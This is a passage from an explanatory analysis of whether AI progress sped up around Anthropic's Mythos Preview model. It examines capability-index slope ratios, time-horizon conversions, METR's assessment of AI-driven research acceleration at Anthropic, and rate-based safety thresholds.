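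The model's score on that test is also uncertain. Anthropic's table gives 77.8%, while a chart from its memorisation analysis implies 84.8%. The post used the lower figure, which Anthropic repeated in later documents. The higher figure would have increased the estimated lead.

Leaving out one benchmark at a time can miss a problem that several benchmarks share. If two coding tests leaked into the training data, removing either one means the other still inflates the combined score. Here, though, results on other tests also suggest a small lead. Mythos Preview was on trend on OSWorld, which tests computer use, and slightly behind OpenAI's best models on BrowseComp, which tests web research, and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work.

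Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty about the AECI, and says that another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It calculates error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These error bars are probably too narrow, because any two of the samples share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average of n scores with variance s², the variance between such samples is:

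(s²/0.8n) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.25 × s²/n

This is a quarter of the usual sampling variance, s²/n, so the error bars would be half as wide as they should be. The index is not a simple average, but the same problem probably affects it. It also affects the range of −1 to 4 months in the table, which comes from Anthropic's error bars.

The first AECI chart also contained a mistake. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (2026), a post by a statistical consultant, Anthropic gave the anchor score of 130 to the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the first, which has the same name. Anthropic corrected this in the system card for Opus 4.7.

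Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), says this mistake probably made an estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview slightly too high. The mistake affects conversions that don't fully correct the scale, but a regression that estimates both a slope and an intercept undoes it, provided all the AECI scores come from the same chart. It also doesn't change the lead in months over Anthropic's own trend.

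### Was Anthropic catching up?

Todd treats the two indices as rival measurements and suspects that Anthropic's contains more coding tasks. A commenter on the post pointed out that the ECI estimate it cites was converted from AECI scores, so the two charts show the same data with different comparison groups. The estimate of 160.35 is more independent because it comes directly from public benchmark scores, and it puts the model only slightly ahead of the industry.

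The usual explanation is that Anthropic had been behind its competitors and caught up. Naam's conversion, described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* (2026), shows Claude models moving from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that this analysis is meaningful.

The figures in *How good is Mythos?* show how much catching up could explain. Opus 4.6 scored 155.2 on the ECI, and the converted score for Mythos Preview is 161. That is a gain of 5.8 points in the two months between the models, or about five months of progress at the industry's pace of 14 points a year:

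| Part of the gain | Months of progress |
|---|---|
| Time between the two models | 2.0 |
| Closing Opus 4.6's gap to the industry trend | 1.4 |
| Lead of Mythos Preview over the industry trend | 1.6 |

Catching up therefore accounts for a little under half of the three months that Anthropic gained on the industry. This estimate is rough because a one-point error in either model's score would shift it by almost a month.

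Todd describes the AECI jump as "six months of progress in two". The table also shows that this puts Mythos Preview four months ahead of trend, rather than six, if the previous model was exactly on trend. The lead is smaller if that model was behind.

Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026) argues that it is nevertheless right to compare Claude models with each other, and attributes the jump to Mythos Preview's larger size. That comparison helps show what changed at Anthropic, but it is little help in judging whether the best available AI is ahead of trend. In the Opus 4.8 system card of May 28, Anthropic still described Mythos Preview as its most capable model, so the jump was more than a brief lead over Anthropic's next release.

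### From an index score to a time horizon

Some analysts converted the AECI jump into a time horizon, which is easier to picture than index points. One forecaster arrived at 87 hours, or more than two working weeks, in four steps:

1. Anthropic's chart gives a slope after Opus 4.6 that is 4.28 times the slope before it.
2. Time horizons had been doubling about every three months, so at 4.28 times that pace they would double every 0.7 months.
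3. The two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would then contain 2.86 doublings.
4. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and 12 × 2^2.86 is 87.

The weakest step is the first, because it relies on a slope measured over a single jump. The steeper slope implies a gain of about 11 points in two months, while the forecaster read only about 8 points off the chart. The result changes a lot with other reasonable inputs:

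| Inputs | Doublings | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's | 2.86 | 87 hours |
| A jump of 8 points at the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year | 2.04 | 49 hours |
| The same jump, with horizons doubling every four months | 1.53 | 35 hours |
| The gain of 5.8 ECI points, with one doubling for every 5 points | 1.16 | 27 hours |

The last row uses the rough relationship that Epoch AI observed when it launched the index.

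*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses a more direct method. It fits a line to earlier models' AECI scores and the logarithms of their time horizons, then extends the line to Mythos Preview. This gives a time horizon of 40.3 hours at a 50% success rate and 5.5 hours at 80%. The line explains more than 99% of the variation at 50%, but this is weaker evidence for the estimate than it seems, because both measures rise steadily over time and Mythos Preview lies beyond the data used for the fit.

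METR's direct measurement was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, as The Decoder reported. Of the two predictions, 40 hours and 87 hours, only the first falls inside this interval. However, METR tested an early version of the model in March, and both predictions concern a later one. METR's longest task takes only 30 hours, so its tests could not confirm either figure. The 80% prediction of 5.5 hours is easier to check because it is well within the range of METR's tasks.

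Errors build up quickly in these conversions because the number of doublings is an exponent:

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(months of progress / doubling time)

Suppose the jump represents 6.1 months of progress and horizons double every 3.5 months. Starting from 12 hours, the central estimate is 40 hours. Now suppose the inputs have these standard errors: half a doubling in the starting horizon, two months in the size of the jump, and half a month in the doubling time. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the result, in doublings, is:

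√(0.5² + (2/3.5)² + (6.1 × 0.5/3.5²)²) = 0.8

The 95% interval then runs from about 14 to 119 hours, which includes both METR's lower bound and the forecaster's 87 hours. The calculation started from Mythos Preview's AECI score, so converting the horizon back into months ahead of trend would add these errors to the estimated lead without adding any information about the model.

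## From one model's lead to a change in the pace of progress

One model's lead doesn't show whether progress has sped up. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its score could have been the first point on a steeper trend line or a one-time jump above the old one. Distinguishing between the two required scores from later models, and the most informative ones were models that Anthropic had not released.

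### A jump and a steeper slope

Analysts measure a change of pace with the slope ratio, the rate of progress after a chosen break date divided by the rate before it. At a ratio of 2, each year brings as much progress as two years did before. If the new rate holds, the lead over the old trend line keeps growing:

months ahead = (slope ratio − 1) × months since the break

At a ratio of 2, a frontier model released six months after the break is six months ahead of the old line. The same formula can convert a lead into a ratio, but the result is misleading soon after the break. A four-month lead implies a ratio of 3 if the model is released two months after the break, but a ratio of about 1.3 if it is released a year after.

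The invented index from the first section shows how the ratio changes as new models appear. It rose one point a month until month 9 and then continued in one of three ways. Here are the slope ratios for a break at month 9, with a line fitted to the month 9 model and all later ones:

| Latest model in the data | Step up, then the old rate | Lone jump | Faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
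| Month 15 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Month 18 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Month 21 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

In month 12, the two series without a lasting speed-up have the higher ratios. In month 15, the step and the faster rate give the same ratio. The step's ratio then falls towards 1, while the faster rate's ratio stays at 1.5.

An analyst can distinguish a step from a faster rate sooner by fitting the second line only to models released after the break, without forcing it to start from the last old model. After a step, this line is higher than the old one but parallel to it. If scores are noisy, the analyst still needs several models. Suppose models appear three months apart and each score has an error of two points. The slope through three models then has a standard error of 0.47 points a month, about the same as the difference between the old rate and the faster one. With five models, which take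 a year to appear, the standard error falls to 0.21.

Counting only frontier models can delay finding out whether one model's lead reflects a change in the pace of progress. In the lone-jump series, the month 15 model only ties the record, so a frontier-only analysis would exclude it and keep giving a ratio of 2.0 until month 18. Anthropic's slope ratio also excludes Opus 4.7 because it didn't set a record.

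What is likely to follow a jump depends on its cause. Todd considers several explanations for Mythos Preview's score. It may have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have caught up with its competitors. Anthropic may also have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. The model costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times larger. Todd notes that the company couldn't keep increasing compute at that rate, so if this explanation is right, progress should return to its earlier pace after a one-time jump. If the cause was AI speeding up AI research, the pace itself could increase.

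Todd also proposed checking the model's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which should be about 6 hours if the model represented six months of progress in two. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, describes METR's chart as showing 4 hours. If horizons double every four months, the shortfall is a little over two months of progress. But METR tested an early version of the model, so the result doesn't rule out a larger jump in the version Anthropic announced.

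### How the break date changes the ratio

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic calculated the slope ratio for three break points and got 4.28, 1.86 and 2.00. The highest figure, for a break at Opus 4.6, depends on the single jump to Mythos Preview. The other two break points are earlier, so the second line includes more models and the jump affects its slope less.

The invented index shows the same effect. The same five scores, through the jump in month 12, give a ratio of 2.0 for a break at month 9, 1.5 for a break at month 6 and 1.3 for a break at month 3.

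For Mythos Preview, the choice of break point matters because Anthropic's threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. The ratio is far above 2 with one break point, exactly 2 with another, and slightly below 2 with a third.

Analysts who choose a break date because the scores seem to bend there also need stronger evidence that the bend is real. If the date was fixed in advance, a statistic above 3.84 on a standard test is significant at the 5% level. If the analyst tries every date in the middle 70% of the record and keeps the one with the highest statistic, that statistic has to exceed 8, because random noise produces an apparent bend somewhere in most records. These thresholds assume long records, and capability indexes have few frontier models, so the test is only a rough guide here.

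### Epoch AI's test of four measures

A more demanding test is whether a curve that bends predicts later models better than a straight line does. In April 2026, Epoch AI applied it to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each:

| Curve | How the rate of progress behaves |
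|---|---|
| Global linear | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Differs between reasoning models and other models, with a separate line for each |
| Piecewise linear | Stays constant or changes once, whichever suits the data better |
| Log-augmented linear | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises with a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
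| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can always fit past scores more closely than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models up to June 2024, predicted the later scores, and measured the errors. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves, and repeated this until it reached the end of the data. Epoch AI decided beforehand that its main measure would be the errors over the next six months, so it could not pick the period that favoured a particular curve.

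It also prepared the data in four ways. One version includes only record-setting models, and another includes the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two give the best score available on each day, one as a staircase and the other with straight lines between the records. The straight lines are used because progress can seem faster on the staircase when companies simply release models more often, which adds steps. The main conclusions were the same for all four versions.

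The ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence that progress since 2023 had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Across these three measures, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's unusual rules, as well as its short record, may be responsible. A model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions.

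Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate. It tested how easily another curve could replace the best-fitting one by leaving out one model at a time, or a tenth of the daily data at a time. On each measure, several other curves that bend upward did about as well as the reasoning split. These curves predict similar progress over the next six months but very different progress in later years, so the test is much better evidence that progress sped up than that it will keep speeding up.

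The acceleration that Epoch AI found began with reasoning models in 2024, well before Mythos Preview, so it can't show whether the pace changed again in 2026. On Epoch AI's public index, progress since September 2024 still fits a straight line.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for a second change of pace in data from inside Anthropic and published its findings on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, staff surveys, data on merged code, and about 15 interviews.

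Mowshowitz quotes METR's estimate that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If that rate held for the whole year, the newest model would be about 11 months ahead of the old trend (interval 6 to 22 months). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes another METR description of the gain, that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

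The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

These assumptions determine the distance between the hardest benchmarks on the scale. Stretching only the upper part of the scale makes recent gains larger relative to earlier ones. If only models since October 2025 score in that part, stretching it by half would raise a ratio of 1.9 to about 2.9, and compressing it by 40% would lower the ratio to 1.1. For an analyst who distrusts the top of the scale, the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval.

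*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. This fits the evidence that Anthropic had been behind and caught up. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The 1.9 ratio is a reasonable estimate of the change at Anthropic, but 1.4 is a better starting point for estimating the change across the industry.

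### The unreleased models

METR's record includes three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that their training ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively. Because these models had no release date, METR used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees, which can put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

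The new models make a lasting change more likely. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support a one-time jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Brinsa's more cautious version of METR's view is that the new models make a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. This version is more convincing because three models released within a few months of one another still leave the new slope uncertain.

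Anthropic reported a lower ratio, 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR said its estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An outside analyst who has only public scores can therefore miss part of a change that is already under way.

METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so the newest points on the line are scores that Anthropic measured. METR could examine sample tasks and how much agents spent on them, which provides some protection against errors, but less than an independent test would.

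### Benchmarks, interviews and surveys

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Some members of the team disagreed. METR reached its overall conclusion by weighing several kinds of evidence informally, and did not calculate the range from a formula. The cyber estimate of May 2026 also pooled evidence informally, but this time METR had to combine benchmark scores with evidence in quite different units.

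The surveys show why simply averaging the evidence would be meaningless. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into them. Even if the answers were accurate, research might not speed up as much, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run.

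In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. The later polls don't fix these problems, so they add little to the benchmark estimate.

The interviews are more useful for explaining how progress could have sped up. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but they tried far more with AI assistance. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR also heard that AI mostly assisted researchers and seldom made important contributions on its own.

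The gain can also be estimated from the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this inference, which assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the true gain is smaller.

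Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction affected a conclusion, but could not show the evidence. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details could help other developers go faster.

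The redactions have little effect on the public claim about the slope ratio, because METR published the estimate, its interval and the alternative results. They are a much bigger obstacle to working out what caused the acceleration.

### How much of the change came from AI

A slope ratio measures how much the pace changed but doesn't identify the cause. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 and that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

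If 80% of the acceleration came from AI, a ratio of 1.9 means that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. At the ends of METR's interval, the same share gives 1.4 and 2.4. METR's estimate is compatible with a doubling due to AI, but its central figures imply a smaller increase.

This helps reconcile METR's finding with Anthropic's public statements. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz cites a factor of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released that month.

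The private version of the August report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the company also wrote that exceeding a factor of 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR is right that, with so much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing, although a company with a threshold at 2 has a reason to care about it.

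The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, according to Naam's summary of their work. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute as the explanation, because companies can also hire more researchers or spend more on experiments. Imas and Garicano's analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI.

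McCandlish said on November 5 that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stands relative to the Responsible Scaling Policy. An estimate of AI's share would be more useful with yearly figures for staff and experiment compute, because readers could then test the alternative explanations.

### Safety thresholds based on the rate of progress

Anthropic's criterion of compressing two years of progress into one corresponds to a slope ratio of 2 sustained for a year. Unlike a threshold based on whether AI can replace researchers, this one can be met if AI greatly speeds up research before fully automating it. In its May review, METR had faulted Anthropic's earlier argument for overlooking that possibility.

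However, the estimate is too uncertain for a sharp threshold. If METR's interval describes a lopsided bell curve around 1.9, the probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%. A company that acts only when the lower end of the interval passes 2 would wait too long if the acceleration is real, while one that acts when the upper end passes 2 would have many false alarms. A policy should therefore specify both the threshold ratio and how likely it must be that the true ratio exceeds it.

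METR's judgement of the models available in July shows how this can affect a decision. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that from her reading of the November assessment and Anthropic's policy, it looked as though Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

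Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common minimum threshold for all developers. They use the rate of progress because automated AI research, unlike a cyberattack, is not tied to one particular route to harm. Their procedure is to measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and then determine whether a new model breaks it. The test is:

rₙ/r₀ ≥ 5 for at least three months

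Here r₀ is the baseline rate of progress and rₙ is the new rate. At the AECI's old pace of 13.6 points a year, a developer would have to gain 17 points in three months to reach the threshold.

The minimum period makes the ratio less sensitive to errors in scores. Suppose the measured gain between two models has an error of three points. At the AECI's old pace, the error in the ratio depends on the time between the models:

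| Time between the models | Error in the slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.6 |
| 3 months | 0.9 |
| 12 months | 0.2 |

By Anthropic's published figures, Mythos Preview doesn't meet either condition. Its highest slope ratio was 4.28, and only two months separated it from Opus 4.6. With the earlier break points, the ratio was less than half the proposed minimum.

A threshold ratio of 5 makes a false alarm from one strong model unlikely, but it could also miss a large change. A developer that doubled its pace would never reach it, even after making ten years of progress in five years. METR's plausible range for Anthropic, which goes up to a ratio of 3, is also below it. Anterola and colleagues intend the threshold as a minimum standard and leave companies free to set stricter, lower ones. That makes the high figure easier to defend, provided developers keep a lower internal threshold such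 as Anthropic's.

### The pace of progress against a forecast

Analysts can also compare the pace of progress with a forecast instead of an earlier trend, as the AI Futures Project did when it graded its scenario *AI 2027*.

Suppose a scenario forecasts that a benchmark score will rise from 50% to 80% in a year, but it actually rises to 71%. In percentage points, the actual pace is 21/30, or 70%, of the forecast pace. On the logit scale, it is 65%. The estimated pace therefore depends on the scale even before the analyst chooses how to pool different measures.

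The forecast also depends on how the figures are pooled. If the scenario places a milestone two years away and real progress continues at 62% of the scenario's pace, the middle of AI Futures Project's figures by category, the milestone is 39 months away. At 84%, the project's median across the individual predictions, it is 29 months away.

Real progress can accelerate even when its pace is below 100% of the scenario's, and the pace can fall further if the scenario accelerates more. For example, if the forecast gains are 10 points in one year and 30 in the next, while the real gains are 8 and 16, real progress has doubled but its pace has fallen from 80% of the forecast to 53%.

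The grading of 2025 and METR's later estimate can therefore both be correct. Mowshowitz considers a doubling by October 2026 to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. He is comparing how much research has sped up, whereas the grading mainly compared the levels that measures had reached in 2025. Someone updating the forecast should make both comparisons, since a scenario can predict benchmark scores that are too high and still predict that AI will speed up research later than it does.

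### Benchmark trends and real research

Benchmark trends are useful for forecasting the pace of research only if they reflect progress on real research tasks, and Naam doubts that they do. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizon for work inside AI companies is about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools.

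Naam finds that time horizons estimated from index scores are 33 times the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, while an expert who already knows the project may finish much faster. Naam says estimates of this difference go up to tenfold. If it is tenfold, the remaining gap is only a factor of three to four, or about two doublings.

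A constant gap between benchmark horizons and horizons on real work would not affect the slope ratio either. If real horizons are always 33 times shorter than the benchmark suggests, they double just as often. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real horizons would reach today's benchmark horizon 20 months from now. Ignoring that delay would be a serious error in a forecast of when AI can automate research, but the delay wouldn't mean that progress had failed to speed up.

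Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If this continues, benchmark scores overstate the pace of progress as well as the level of capability. But the data cover only a few months at one company, and OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports.

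Data from real work also has a selection problem. Researchers choose which tasks to give AI, and they may give it harder ones as models improve. The success rate at a given task length could then stay flat even though the newer models would do much better on last year's tasks. OpenAI could test this by having new models attempt a fixed sample of old internal tasks.

AI can also speed up research when its time horizon is short. If it reliably completes many 15-minute jobs, a researcher can run more experiments without ever giving it a week-long project. This is roughly what Anthropic's employees described to METR. The time horizon for autonomous work can therefore be a poor measure of how much AI helps people.

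METR accepts part of the objection. Its estimate of a doubling applies only to well-specified tasks, and it warned that benchmarks with easily graded answers could overstate the improvement in messier work. In a later update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) maintain that capabilities relevant to AI research are rising fast but becoming harder to measure.

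Naam's data and METR's assessment cover different companies, so neither can refute the other. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has not published monthly success rates by task length. If it published them for the period since October 2025, analysts could compare growth in real horizons with growth in the AECI at the same company.
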